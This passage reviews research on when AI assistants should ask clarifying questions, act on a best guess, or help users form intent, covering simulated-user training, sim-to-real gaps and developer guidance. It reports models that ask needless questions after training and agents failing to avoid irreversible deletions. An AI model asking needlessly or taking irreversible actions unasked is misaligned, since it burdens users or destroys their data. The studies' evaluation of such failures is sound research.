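
### Judging a reply by the next exchange

To compare asking with answering, Zhang and colleagues have their model write six clarifying questions and one direct answer for each query. Several simulated users, who each want a different answer, then respond to each question. If the query is about football, one user might mean American football and another soccer. The model then answers each user, and a question's score is the share of users who get the answer they wanted.

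With two users, a direct answer satisfies one of them and scores 0.5. A question that distinguishes between the two sports can score 1. An irrelevant question also scores 0.5, but the direct answer wins the tie, which discourages needless questions. The researchers then use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the better reply in each pair more probable and the worse one less probable.

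Three small models were tested on 1,960 queries. They were scored by F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and falls when a model gives wrong answers or misses right ones.

| Training | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always ask, imitating example questions | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always ask, with ratings of single replies | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
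| Always ask, with simulated later turns | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Choose whether to ask, with simulated later turns | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

A reward model trained on 3.8 million comparisons rated the single replies, yet its ratings helped much less than looking one exchange ahead. This result is better evidence against single-reply ratings than the researchers' speculation about existing assistants.

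The size of the gain is harder to interpret. Asking also raised Llama 2's score on unambiguous queries, from 25.4 to 38.3, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that clarifying questions can help a model find the right answer in general. But their simulated users already know the answer they want. Although the researchers discarded replies that stated it outright, the rest could still contain strong hints, which real people who ask a factual question usually can't give.

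The models were also poor at deciding when to ask. Llama 2's choices agreed 53.7% of the time with human judgements of which queries were ambiguous, compared with 52.1% for random choices. A separate model trained only to make this decision reached 59.0%.

### CollabLLM and its user study

CollabLLM looks further ahead and counts more than the final answer. Wu and colleagues score a conversation as

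R = task success − min(λ × length, 1) + engagement

Length is the amount of text the user has to read and write, λ sets how heavily it counts, and a language model rates engagement from 0 to 1. A single reply's score is the average result of several continuations of the conversation, in which GPT-4o-mini plays a user with a hidden goal. Looking two exchanges ahead gave the best balance between performance and the amount of computation. Training then makes the model more likely to give replies with higher scores.

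Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on three kinds of task and compared it with the same model instructed to ask follow-up questions. The best-known version of their method raised the share of working programs from 11.0% to 13.0% and the share of correct maths answers from 12.5% to 16.5%. These gains are modest, but they report an average improvement of 18.5% because they measure it relative to low starting scores. Ratings of interactivity rose by 46.3%, but the training reward included a similar rating.

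The habit also carried over to a reading comprehension test. The trained model asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions, compared with 16% for the original model. It also did so on 28% of the clear questions, up from 10%.

Unlike the other training methods here, CollabLLM was also tested with a large group of real people. Wu and colleagues recruited 201 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. Each received a random type of document (a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement), picked a topic and noted brief ideas. They then wrote the document with one of three unnamed assistants (the original Llama model, the same model with instructions to ask questions, or CollabLLM) in a conversation of at least eight turns. Participants rated the conversation every three turns, and at the end they rated the document and the overall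 experience from 1 to 10.

| Measure | Original model | CollabLLM |
|---|---|---|
| Rated the document 8 or higher | 88.5% | 91.4% |
| Rated the document 9 or higher | 39.3% | 56.9% |
| Found the assistant highly engaging | 42.6% | 63.8% |

Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with CollabLLM than with the original model, and people spent 10.4% less time, or about three minutes less in a half-hour conversation. They also finished 15.6% faster than people whose assistant was only instructed to ask questions. One person using the instructed assistant complained that it "asked me the same questions over and over". A CollabLLM user similarly complained about having to repeat information, but another said it made them think of things they had never thought of.

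The study shows that a model can learn from simulated users to ask questions that real people find worthwhile. It doesn't show how people react when they want a quick result, because the job required a long conversation. The participants also judged their own documents, so a pleasant conversation may have raised their opinion of the writing.

### Telling the model what a question costs

A habit that suits someone drafting a personal statement may annoy someone who wants a quick fact. Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, therefore train a model to adjust to costs that appear in its instructions. The reward is

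R = accuracy − α × number of questions − β × number of words in the answer

with accuracy on a scale from 0 to 100. One of their queries asks how many national basketball championships Louisville has, which could refer to the men's or the women's team. The model can ask which one, give both figures, or guess. If asking would raise the expected accuracy by 10 points, it is worth doing when α is 2 but not when α is 20. Giving both figures makes sense when β is low, but on a small screen or in a spoken answer, the extra words may cost too much.

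During training, one copy of Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, plays the user and another plays the assistant, under varying penalties. The researchers find the course of action that does best on average across all readings of the query, such as asking one question and then answering. They then train the assistant on the best conversations that follow it. Simply copying the conversation with the highest reward would be risky, because the assistant may have made a lucky guess.

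They compared the trained model with two larger Google models that received the same costs in their instructions but no special training. The table shows how often each model asked a question.

| Model | α = 0 | α = 2 | α = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained Gemma 2 9B | 54.8% | 42.7% | 18.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.6% | 34.2% | 49.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 33.9% | 29.8% | 22.4% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash asked more questions as the cost of asking rose. Gemini 3 Flash asked fewer, so newer models may need less training to respond correctly to the cost. The trained model also adjusted sensibly to costs that were not used in its training.

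On ambiguous questions about financial documents, its reward was 54.3, compared with 45.5 for always asking and 42.4 for always answering. Its choices on individual queries were less reliable. When raising α from 0 to 20 changed the best course of action, the model switched correctly in 45% of cases on general knowledge and 62% on the financial documents. Berant and colleagues limited the model to one question per conversation. They leave open how an assistant would learn the costs from its user, so someone still has to supply them, as with value of information.

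### Questions before a long research task

A wrong guess wastes more time when the agent works for half an hour before anyone sees the result. *IntentRL* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to question the user before a research agent starts browsing the web and writing a report. For example, a product manager who asks for a report on research agents may care only about commercial products, but an agent that doesn't ask might fill the report with technical designs.

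Few records exist of people explaining what they want from such reports, so Luo and colleagues build training data from 50 detailed research tasks. They remove the explicit limits from each task, which leaves a vague request and a list of things to ask about. They also add preferences derived from the report's grading rubric, such as which perspective the report should take. Some questions make sense only after others, so they record these dependencies in a graph. Different paths through the graph produce 371 sequences of questions, with 2,347 turns of dialogue.

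The model first learns from these ready-made dialogues, earning a higher reward the closer its question is in meaning to something it should ask at that point. It also gets a bonus of 1 for asking one question in a message, 0.5 for two, and none for more. After this stage, the model still repeated itself, asked irrelevant questions and failed to adapt to replies, so in a second stage it practises with a simulated user and loses reward for those faults.

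Luo and colleagues report that the trained model uncovered more of the user's intent and led to better reports than the clarification steps built into commercial research products. The advantage grew when a more capable agent did the research. However, the conversation always lasts a fixed number of turns, so the model doesn't learn when to stop asking. Because some of the preferences come from grading rubrics, it may also learn to ask about things that matter to a grader but not necessarily to a particular reader.

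### Rewarding questions against a checklist

*When and What to Ask* (Zhao, Fang and Cheng, 2026) also rewards each question directly. Its test, AskBench, turns ordinary exam questions into conversations. A question about a 65-year-old man with diabetes, high blood pressure and sudden chest pain becomes one about "a patient" with chest pain, and the missing details go on a checklist. Another language model plays the user, reveals only what the assistant asks for, and grades the answer. Half of the 800 conversations leave out details in this way. In the other half, the user states something false that the assistant has to correct.

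The same checklist supplies the training rewards:

| What the model does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Answers before the last turn | −2.0 |
| Asks about nothing on the checklist | −0.8 |
| Asks about some of the checklist | 0.8 |
| Asks about all of it | 1.0 |
| Answers correctly on the last turn | 1.0 |
| Answers wrongly on the last turn | −1.0 |
| Is still asking on the last turn | −2.0 |

This training raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, from 33.2% to 61.5% on questions with missing details. The model obtained every missing detail before answering in 67.9% of cases, up from 21.4%. Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 56.7% accuracy but obtained all the details only 12.4% of the time, so it must often have answered correctly by guessing the details it lacked.

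The training also made the model ask unnecessary questions. On a separate set of tasks, the original Qwen always answered clear requests directly, but the trained model did so only 62.5% of the time. The test may have included as few as eight clear tasks, since every score on it is a multiple of one eighth. A version trained on false statements asked at least one redundant question in 46.3% of conversations about them. Zhao and colleagues suggest tuning this caution to how much interaction people will accept. The reward probably explains much of the caution, because every training query had something wrong with it and answering early always brought the heaviest penalty.

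### Simulated users make the job too easy

All these methods depend on simulated users, mainly because training takes so many conversations. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) estimates that 64 conversations on each of 1,000 tasks would cost about $1,100 with a suitable simulated user. Wu and colleagues paid their participants $10 per conversation, and at that rate the same 64,000 conversations would cost $640,000.

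The main objection is that the model adapts to a simulated user who doesn't behave like a person. The model could learn to ask too little if the simulated user volunteers everything, or too much if the simulated user patiently answers every question. Critics also object that the simulated user's goal is fixed from the start.

Several recent studies measure the difference between simulated and real users with τ-bench, a test in which an agent handles customer-service requests for a shop or an airline. The agent can look up and change records but has to follow company policy. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in 165 of these tasks, then ran the same tasks with 31 simulated users, using GPT-5.2 as the agent throughout.

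| Measure | People | Simulated user |
|---|---|---|
| Short messages | 29.0% | 1.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Polite messages | 15.3% | 49.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Messages that express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% (GPT-4o) |
| Messages that switch to another approach | 8.4% | 19.1% (GPT-4o) |
| Identifying details per message | 2.6 | 4.8 (UserLM-8B) |

A typical person would ask for help with a return and give a first name, while a simulated user might give a full name, email address, order number and date. When something went wrong, people were more likely to complain, while simulated users tended to politely try another approach. The counts behind these comparisons are approximate because they rely on matching words and patterns.

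The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated users. It succeeded less often with four models built to imitate people or play characters than it did with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to those models' difficulty in following the instructions for the role. More capable models weren't consistently more realistic.

GPT-5.1, when simulating users, also rated the agent as much more human-like than people did and reported more willingness to use it again. This matters for methods like CollabLLM that use a language model's ratings as part of the reward. Of the conversations that the benchmark's automatic check marked as failures, people considered 70.6% successful.

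Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found in *Lost in Simulation* that the error varies with the task and the person. They had people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria work on 18 shopping tasks with GPT-4o as the agent. On tasks where the agent had always failed with simulated users, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with Americans. On tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time with simulated users, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with Americans. Some of the first gap is probably chance, because the researchers sorted the tasks using just five simulated runs of each, and the agent may have failed all five through bad luck. Across all 18 tasks, the average success rate was 50% with simulated users and 45.2% with Americans.

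The differences between groups are harder to explain that way. The agent completed 50.6% of tasks for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English, and simulated users predicted the results less well for the latter group. A model that learns to ask questions by practicing with simulated users may therefore serve some people worse than others.

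Simulated users don't follow their instructions consistently. Jain and Sandhu tested GPT-5.5 on 375 tasks with seven simulated users, and its average score ranged from 64.4% to 79.6% depending on the simulated user. In 24.4% of the successful conversations, the simulated user had broken a rule of its role. One said it was turning off airplane mode on its phone but never did. The most common fault was giving information before the agent asked for it, despite clear instructions to wait.

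This fault hardly changed the agent's success rate, so a developer looking only at scores would miss it. But in successful conversations with users who gave too much away, the agent asked 0.26 fewer questions and used its tools 1.06 fewer times on average, so it earned the same reward for finding out less. Jain and Sandhu didn't train any models, but training that repeated this pattern thousands of times could weaken the habit of asking that it is meant to build.

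### Checking simulated users against people

Supporters of training with simulated users can point to CollabLLM, which learned this way and still helped real people. Researchers have also tested their models with unfamiliar simulated users. Zhang and colleagues used one kind for training and another for testing, STaR-GATE's improvement held up with two other models playing the user, and Berant and colleagues got similar results when they replaced their simulated user. Such tests can show that a model hasn't just learned the quirks of one simulated user, but they can't rule out faults that language models share. Zhou and colleagues found broadly similar gaps across all 31 of their simulated users.

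Developers can also make the simulated user less helpful. Deng and colleagues noticed that if the simulated user reveals the goal when asked a vague question, the model can earn the reward without learning to ask well. Their simulated user therefore gives information only when a question is specific and relevant. Zhao and colleagues imitated an impatient user by allowing the model only one question before it had to answer. Their trained Qwen model correctly answered 27.1% of questions with missing details, compared with 1.8% for the untrained version. Much of that gap comes from following the format, though, because the general-purpose models often answered when they were supposed to ask. The inattentive user in REVOIR's tests, who dismissed a fifth of the agent's messages, is probably closer to the users an agent will meet.

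Better instructions alone are not enough to make a simulated user behave more like a person. Zhou and colleagues rewrote GPT-5 mini's instructions to reflect what they had learned about people, and tested them on 50 tasks. Some habits became more realistic, but the model's overall score for similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. People compared with one another scored 92.7.

They advise keeping simulated users for broad comparisons, then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks that covers every subject and includes easy and hard cases. If the agents' ranking changes, the simulated result isn't reliable. This check has limits, since the people in these studies played customers from a written description, and all three studies were about customer service.

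Checking finished agents also doesn't show how a poor simulated user affects a model during training. Jain and Sandhu propose testing this directly by training models with more and less faithful simulated users and comparing how the models behave.

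## Act on the best reading and accept corrections

A model that learns from whole conversations has reason to ask only when mistakes are hard to fix, and many are easy to fix. The principal can correct a clumsy email draft with one sentence and restore an archived report with a few clicks. Supporters of acting first therefore want the agent to do the task, show the principal what it did, and ask first only in the few cases where a wrong guess would do lasting harm.

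The principal has to answer every question the agent asks, but has to make a correction only when the agent was wrong. A draft can also reveal a misunderstanding faster than a question, because the agent can only ask about things it knows it is unsure of. If it asks "Archive or delete?" and the principal replies "archive", the principal still doesn't know that the agent counts last spring's audit papers as old. The principal would see that at once in a list of the files the agent had moved, and could say "not those" more easily than define "old" in full.

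### The folder example with corrections

In the original folder example, archiving the reports without asking was worth 8.8, and asking first was worth 9 once the agent had paid 1 for the question. That calculation gave the principal no chance to object. Suppose they can, that objecting costs them 0.5, and that the agent then deletes the reports, which restores the full value of 10. Archiving at once is now worth

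0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (10 − 0.5) = 9.85

In general, acting first is better when

chance of a wrong reading × cost of a correction < cost of asking

Here the left side is 0.15 and the right side is 1. Even an agent that always guessed wrong would do better to act here than to ask, because making a correction is less of a burden than answering a question. REVOIR likewise asked fewer questions when simulated users could correct it.

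This result depends on strong assumptions: the principal notices the mistake, somebody can undo it completely, and reporting it takes little effort. The table shows what happens when these assumptions or the agent's belief change.

| Situation | Archive at once | Delete at once | Ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% chance that the principal wants deletion, corrections cost 0.5 | 9.85 | −25 | 9 |
| Same, but the principal never notices a wrong archive | 8.8 | −25 | 9 |
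| Same, and a privacy law required deletion | 1 | −25 | 9 |
| Principal notices, but a correction costs 3.5 | 8.95 | −25 | 9 |
| 95% chance that the principal wants deletion, corrections cost 0.5 | 9.53 | 7.5 | 9 |
| Same, and the agent can restore deleted reports from a backup | 9.53 | 9.98 | 9 |

In the ordinary case, archiving at once is better than asking even if the principal notices only one mistake in five, because an unnoticed mistake does little harm. Under the privacy law, archiving at once is better only if the principal would notice more than nine mistakes in ten.

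The two bottom rows show why it matters whether an action can be undone. An agent that is 95% sure the principal wants the reports deleted should still archive them if it can't undo a deletion. If it finds a backup, deleting becomes the best choice, and the agent has learned this without asking the principal.

If making a correction sets the principal back more than about 3.3 points, asking first is better. Above 4 points, the principal gains nothing by complaining, because an unwanted archive is only 4 points worse than the right result. They put up with the archive, and the agent may take their silence for approval. Corrections can become this burdensome in long tasks because later work builds on the mistake.

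### Ask the principal or check the world

An agent can fill some gaps by itself, for example by checking for a backup. In *Clarify the User or Verify the World?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sorted 19,022 events from τ-bench, the customer-service test, by where the missing information could be found. In 89.1% of cases it was in the world, such as in a database or a company policy, and in the other 10.9% it had to come from the user.

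This supports looking things up, although a test built around databases and policies will contain many facts to look up. The count also gives every event the same weight, even though a single missing preference can ruin a task. In one example from the paper, a customer wants a later flight. One agent asks for a ticket number it could have found itself, and the task stalls. Another looks up the reservation and the available flights but never asks what "later" means, and books the wrong flight.

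The researchers' system, PROUR, chooses between asking, checking and acting at each step:

1. A language model proposes five interpretations of what the user wants.
2. For each interpretation, it estimates how probable each possible next action is.
3. The system calculates how uncertain the next action remains within each interpretation, and takes the average. It also calculates how much the interpretations disagree about the action.
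4. If the disagreement is above 0.25, the agent asks the user. Otherwise, if the remaining uncertainty is above 0.20, it checks the world with tools that can't change anything. If both are low, it acts.

The disagreement is the entropy of the averaged action probabilities minus the average entropy within each interpretation. With two equally likely interpretations, the folder example gives these results:

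| What the agent does not know | Next action under each interpretation | Disagreement | Remaining uncertainty | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to archive or delete | Archive under one, delete under the other | 1 bit | 0 | Ask |
| Which of two drives holds the reports | Either drive, equally likely, under both | 0 | 1 bit | Check |
| Whether the space is for photographs or videos | Archive under both | 0 | 0 | Act |

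PROUR asks before it checks because the right thing to look up may depend on what the user wants. Like value-of-information reasoning, it ignores differences in intent that don't change the action. But it doesn't consider how bad a mistake would be. If one reading has a 2% probability, five random samples will miss it about 90% of the time, even if it's the reading in which deleting the reports loses a lawsuit.

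A second model, the small Qwen3-1.7B, writes the questions and checks after training on 500 retail conversations. In training, its questions received the information-gain reward that Deng and colleagues had used, and its checks received a higher reward when the evidence made the correct next action more likely. The table shows the percentage of 115 new retail tasks and 50 airline tasks that the agent completed.

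| Method | Retail | Airline | Average | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent without PROUR | 16.8% | 18.0% | 17.4% | 28.9 |
| Questions only | 24.3% | 26.0% | 25.2% | 23.2 |
| Checks only | 15.7% | 30.0% | 22.9% | 30.7 |
| A language model chooses between them | 23.5% | 28.0% | 25.8% | 23.4 |
| PROUR | 27.0% | 29.3% | 28.2% | 21.3 |

PROUR looked things up an average of 4.8 times per task and asked 2.2 questions. But with lookups alone, it did slightly worse in retail than the agent without PROUR, which is evidence against relying on lookup for everything. The gaps between PROUR and the simpler methods are small for a test of this size, since one airline task is worth two percentage points. Success rates were low partly because the agent was a small model, Qwen3-8B. With the stronger DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the agent, PROUR raised the average success rate from 37.1% to 48.2%.

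### Limits that the principal never mentions

An agent that seldom asks has to notice for itself when something needs checking. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tests this with 205 scenarios on a simulated iPhone. The user makes a simple request, and the agent can't ask the user questions but can discover the unstated requirements by looking around the phone.

In one scenario, the user wants to connect a colleague's AirPods so that the two of them can listen to a podcast with one earbud each. Besides connecting the AirPods, the agent has to switch on mono audio so that both people hear the full sound, and centre the balance, which is set far to one side. Changing the mono setting pauses the podcast, so the agent also has to make sure it is playing afterwards. Most users would find a question about mono audio baffling, and the agent can work out the answer from the request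 and the phone's settings.

One language model simulates the phone, and another checks the result against a list of criteria. An agent passes only if it meets all of them. Of the 16 models tested, OpenAI's GPT-5.2-pro did best, passing 48.3% of the scenarios. It met 72.7% of the criteria in an average scenario, so it still met some of the criteria in many of the scenarios it failed.

Acting first is safe only if the agent recognises what it can't undo, so the results on irreversible harm matter most for this approach. For example, a user who asks an agent to delete old documents to free up space would expect it to spare active projects and files without a backup. Claude Opus 4.5 did best on the 56 scenarios of this kind and passed half of them.

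These percentages probably understate how well the models handle everyday requests. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter made scenarios harder until a model failed, and kept only those that at least one leading model failed and at least one passed. The models are also about a year old. Their successors may do much better, but newer releases did not always score higher on this test. GPT-5 passed 44.9% of scenarios, GPT-5.1 20.5% and GPT-5.2 33.7%.

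The researchers examined 156 attempts that met only some of the criteria and in which the agent could have found the missing information. Agents often acted on what they saw first without looking further, for example without checking the calendar for conflicts. In other attempts, they missed related settings or changed a setting without checking whether the change should be temporary. Extra reasoning raised the pass rate by at most 1.5 percentage points. The agents couldn't ask questions, so the test doesn't show how many of these failures asking would have prevented.

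### Several readings in one reply

Sometimes the agent doesn't have to choose a reading. In *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, Saparina and Lapata (2025) train a model to list the plausible interpretations of a request and give an answer for each. For example, a user asks a film database for "horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget". The budget could apply to both genres or only to the thrillers, so the model writes a labeled query for each meaning. The user picks one, with no further exchange.

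The training needs only examples with their correct answers. If an ambiguous request has two correct answers, the model scores 0.5 for finding one and 1 for finding both, with no penalty for adding a wrong third. This encourages it to cover every reading. On a clear request, it scores 1 for giving only the correct answer and 0.5 if it adds another, which discourages it from inventing ambiguity.

Saparina and Lapata trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with this method, and it found every correct answer for 74.1% of ambiguous database requests. A 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model given only instructions to list the readings found them all for 18.3%. On ambiguous questions about a passage of text, the trained model found every answer 61.0% of the time, compared with 50.4% for the best larger model.

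The user has more to read. On clear questions about a passage, only 40.7% of the trained model's answers matched the correct one, almost the same as before training, so the penalty for extra answers had little effect there. It worked much better on clear database requests, where the figure rose from 18.8% to 74.7%. Saparina and Lapata argue that where safety matters, giving too many plausible readings is better than silently committing to a wrong one. They allow up to five readings and suggest that clarifying questions may suit requests with more.

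They also compared their model with ACT, an earlier method that trains a model to ask clarifying questions. Their model scored 83.0 and ACT scored 75.1 on how close their answers were in meaning to the correct ones. The two methods used different underlying models, so the gap doesn't show that listing answers is better than asking.

Listing the possible readings of a request works best when the result is something to read. An agent can list the files that fit each meaning of "old" and let the principal choose, but it can't both archive and delete the same reports.

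### What developers tell their models to do

Developers also give their models written guidance on unclear requests. In the October 2025 version of its published guidance, the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) told its models to give "a robust answer or a safe guess" where possible, state their assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate but avoid trivial ones. It also told them to assume that users want roughly what an average, reasonable person would want.

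The instructions were more cautious for agents. When the user's goals were unclear, the model was to minimise irreversible harm from a misunderstanding and to prefer actions it could easily undo over ones the user would have to undo. In one example, a user asks the assistant to unsubscribe from unread newsletters and delete old promotional emails. Although the user explicitly said "delete", the assistant in the recommended reply proposes the safer default of archiving the emails. It also offers to show the list of newsletters first, and asks whether this plan is all right.

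For longer tasks, OpenAI wanted the model and the user to agree beforehand on what the model could do, what it could spend, and when it had to stop and ask. Before booking a business trip to London, for instance, the model lists its assumptions, including non-stop flights and a $4,000 budget, and invites corrections. The user can correct several guesses in one reply, before the model spends any money on them.

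OpenAI replaced this text on 29 October 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement where their instructions don't cover the situation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that a new part explains how models should use earlier conversations, memories and other context to understand what people want. OpenAI cautions that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", as quoted in KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026).

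In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compares the old and new versions of the spec. He describes changes under which a model facing an ambiguous request should cover all the readings if it can, and otherwise seek clarification as needed or offer safer alternatives. It should also check with users who might not endorse their request on reflection. Users previously could not override the section on controlling side effects, but it is now a default that they can explicitly override. A user could therefore tell an agent to stop being careful about deletions, although Mowshowitz reports an assessment by Anthropic's Claude Opus that this changes little in practice.

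Mowshowitz describes the Model Spec as principles and rules of action. He says Anthropic's equivalent, the constitution for its Claude models, emphasises character and virtue instead, and he thinks the latest update has, if anything, widened the difference. When a request is ambiguous, an approach based on character would leave more to the model's judgement, while explicit rules make it easier for outsiders to check whether a model did what its developer intended.

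The new Model Spec also limits how far a model may act on its own reading of a person. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns that a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines human agency. If the model expects a user to regret sending an angry email, it can say so and help them think it over, but it must not treat its prediction as a decision the user has made.

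## Help people form their intent

Someone who asks an agent for help with a personal statement may not yet know what it should be about, which leaves the agent nothing definite to guess or ask about. Yet an agent that acts on its best reading of a request assumes that the principal already has a definite intent, as do most agents that ask questions first. *Conversations in Space* (2026), which reviews earlier studies of how people use language models, describes users as forming and refining their intent while they interact. Some researchers conclude that a good agent should help people work out what they want.

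### Preferences that depend on the question

The idea that people form preferences when someone asks about them comes from psychology. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, asked 173 students to choose between pairs of imaginary bets such as this one:

| Bet | Chance of winning | Win | Loss | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
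| Safe bet | 99% | $4 | $1 | $3.95 |
| Long shot | 33% | $16 | $2 | $3.94 |

About an hour later, the students named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Someone who prefers the safe bet should want more money for it. But 127 of the students put a higher price on the long shot every time they had chosen the safe bet. They had rated the preferences they later reversed as just as strong as the others, so they weren't indifferent between the bets.

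*Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1972) repeated the experiment at a Las Vegas casino, where 44 people played with their own money. They chose the safer bet 229 times, and in 185 of those cases (81%) they later put a higher price on the long shot. The opposite reversal happened in only 10% of cases, so carelessness is an unlikely explanation.

According to the researchers, people who set a price start from the amount they could win and don't lower it enough to allow for the risk, but they don't have that starting point when they choose between two bets. An experimenter can exploit the inconsistency. Suppose a player values the long shot at $6 and the safe bet at $4, but would rather play the safe bet. The experimenter sells them the long shot for $6, swaps it for the safe bet and buys that back for $4. The player has lost $2 without playing either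 bet.

In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), Slovic recounts how economists tried to eliminate these reversals with larger stakes, clearer explanations and experiments run by economists instead of psychologists. They succeeded only in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Slovic concludes that people often construct their preferences on the spot, especially when the options are complex or unfamiliar, such as careers or surgical treatments.

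The form of a question can affect the answer, which is a problem for active preference elicitation. In one study that Slovic describes, people chose between two road safety programmes, and 67% chose the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other people filled in a missing figure to make the two programmes equally attractive, and only 4% of their answers implied the same choice. An agent that asks for comparisons and one that asks for amounts could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same person, even if both update their beliefs correctly.

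### The Fantasia argument

Jo and colleagues apply this research to AI assistants. In the 1940 film *Fantasia*, Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to carry water and falls asleep, and the broom keeps going until the room floods. Jo and colleagues call it a Fantasia interaction when an AI system similarly commits to one interpretation of a prompt that was only an early sign of what the person wanted.

They attribute the problem partly to users, who prefer quick results to planning, don't know what else the system could do for them, and struggle to put what they want into words. Developers contribute by training models to follow instructions as written and by offering a single text box that encourages one-off requests. Subscribers pay nothing extra for another prompt, so they have little reason to think first.

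Jo and colleagues describe three ways in which such interactions fail:

- **Acting too early:** The system does the task before the person has worked out what they want. An applicant who asks for a personal statement may get a draft that misses the point and then spend more time editing it.
- **False satisfaction:** The person likes the result but still has the underlying problem. Someone who is burnt out may ask for productivity tips, feel better for a day and soon need more tips.
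- **Anchoring:** The first result limits what the person goes on to consider. The applicant may keep the draft's structure and themes without exploring a different story.

Anchoring weakens the case for acting first and accepting corrections. If a draft changes what the principal wants, the lack of a correction isn't good evidence that the agent understood them.

Jo and colleagues propose that the model choose among four actions at each turn. It can suggest other kinds of help, ask for missing information, help the person work out their goals, or do the task if the intent is clear. To help with goals, it might suggest things to consider or break the task into parts. Developers could train the model to choose by weighing the eventual result against the burden on the user. They could also adapt the help to the stage of the work, since a writer looking for ideas needs different help from one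 polishing a final draft.

### Eleven requests for two trained models

Jo and colleagues also tried CollabLLM and STaR-GATE, two models trained to ask questions, on 11 requests about writing, personal advice, maths and coding. They submitted each request with and without background information about the user.

One user was a beginner whose Python program should have added the numbers from 1 to 10 but printed 9. CollabLLM corrected the line that printed the wrong variable, but didn't explain that Python's `range(1, 10)` stops at 9. STaR-GATE offered no correction. Given the user's background, it asked which aspects of the code the user found "most interesting".

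Background information sometimes made CollabLLM ask fewer questions. In all three requests for advice about studying, it asked a question when it had no information about the user, but gave general advice instead when it was told that the user was a doctoral student with depression. Jo and colleagues conclude that CollabLLM often acts too early and STaR-GATE often asks too many questions.

This is weak evidence about AI assistants in general. The researchers wrote the requests, decided what an ideal reply would be and judged the outputs themselves. In one case they criticise CollabLLM for giving a full solution without asking anything, but the reply they quote asks which features the user wants to start with. Both models are small and old by current standards, and STaR-GATE's training did not cover when not to ask.

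### Governing how preferences change

If people form preferences while they use an AI system, its design will affect what they come to want. Kanwal and Tran argue in *Constructive Alignment* (2026) that developers should therefore govern both how well a system satisfies people's preferences and how it changes them. They divide preferences into short-term wants, practical goals, long-term commitments tied to a person's identity, and values. These can conflict, and all can change.

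In an assistance game, the person's preferences θ are usually fixed. Kanwal and Tran let them change along with the state of the world x and the person's beliefs b:

(x_{t+1}, θ_{t+1}, b_{t+1}) ~ P(· | x_t, θ_t, b_t, a_t, m_t)

The formula gives the probability of each possible next state. This probability depends on the agent's action a and the interaction design m, which covers how the agent presents information and options. For example, an agent could offer "archive" and "delete" side by side, or with "archive" already selected.

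The agent tries to improve the person's well-being within five constraints:

| Constraint | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Inner coherence | The agent limits conflict between kinds of preference, such as a job taken to support a family that leaves no time for them |
| Reflective endorsement | The person, looking back, doesn't wish things had gone differently |
| Bounded influence | The agent doesn't move preferences too far from where they would otherwise have gone |
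| Epistemic integrity | The agent doesn't add to factual errors that affect what the person wants |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | The less sure the agent is of what the person wants, the more it keeps their options open |

Under bounded influence, Kanwal and Tran compare a person's preferences at each step with what they would have been under a baseline, such as minimal intervention. They limit both the difference at each step and the sum of the differences over time. If an agent moves someone's preferences by 0.1 and they stay there, the sum is 1 after ten steps and 10 after a hundred, although the preferences haven't changed since the first step. Any lasting change will therefore eventually exceed a fixed limit on the sum, even if the change is a lifelong interest in mathematics that someone gained from a tutoring agent. Kanwal and Tran suggest using a human tutor as the baseline in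 education, which would allow changes of this kind.

They offer the framework as a starting point and leave open how to measure preferences and where to set the limits. They also think the requirements should grow with a system's influence, so an agent that tidies one folder would need far fewer safeguards than a companion someone talks to every day.

### Reflective dialogue

Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, tested whether a conversation could help people explain what they meant by "respectful" behaviour. They showed 21 participants a simulated orchard in which agents picked apples and collected rubbish. The system worked as follows:

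1. It showed the participant a few contrasting examples of an agent's behaviour and asked whether each was respectful, and why.
2. GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, guessed what the participant was basing these judgements on and suggested other things to consider.
3. The participant responded and could revise their judgements.
4. The system asked about the example it was least sure of, then used the whole conversation to judge new ones.

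Participants then labelled 50 more scenarios. With respectful and disrespectful cases weighted equally, the system predicted their labels with 68% accuracy, compared with 59% for a version without the reflective part of the conversation. In a second study, nine people judged moral dilemmas for a self-driving car, and accuracy was 65% with reflection and 53% without.

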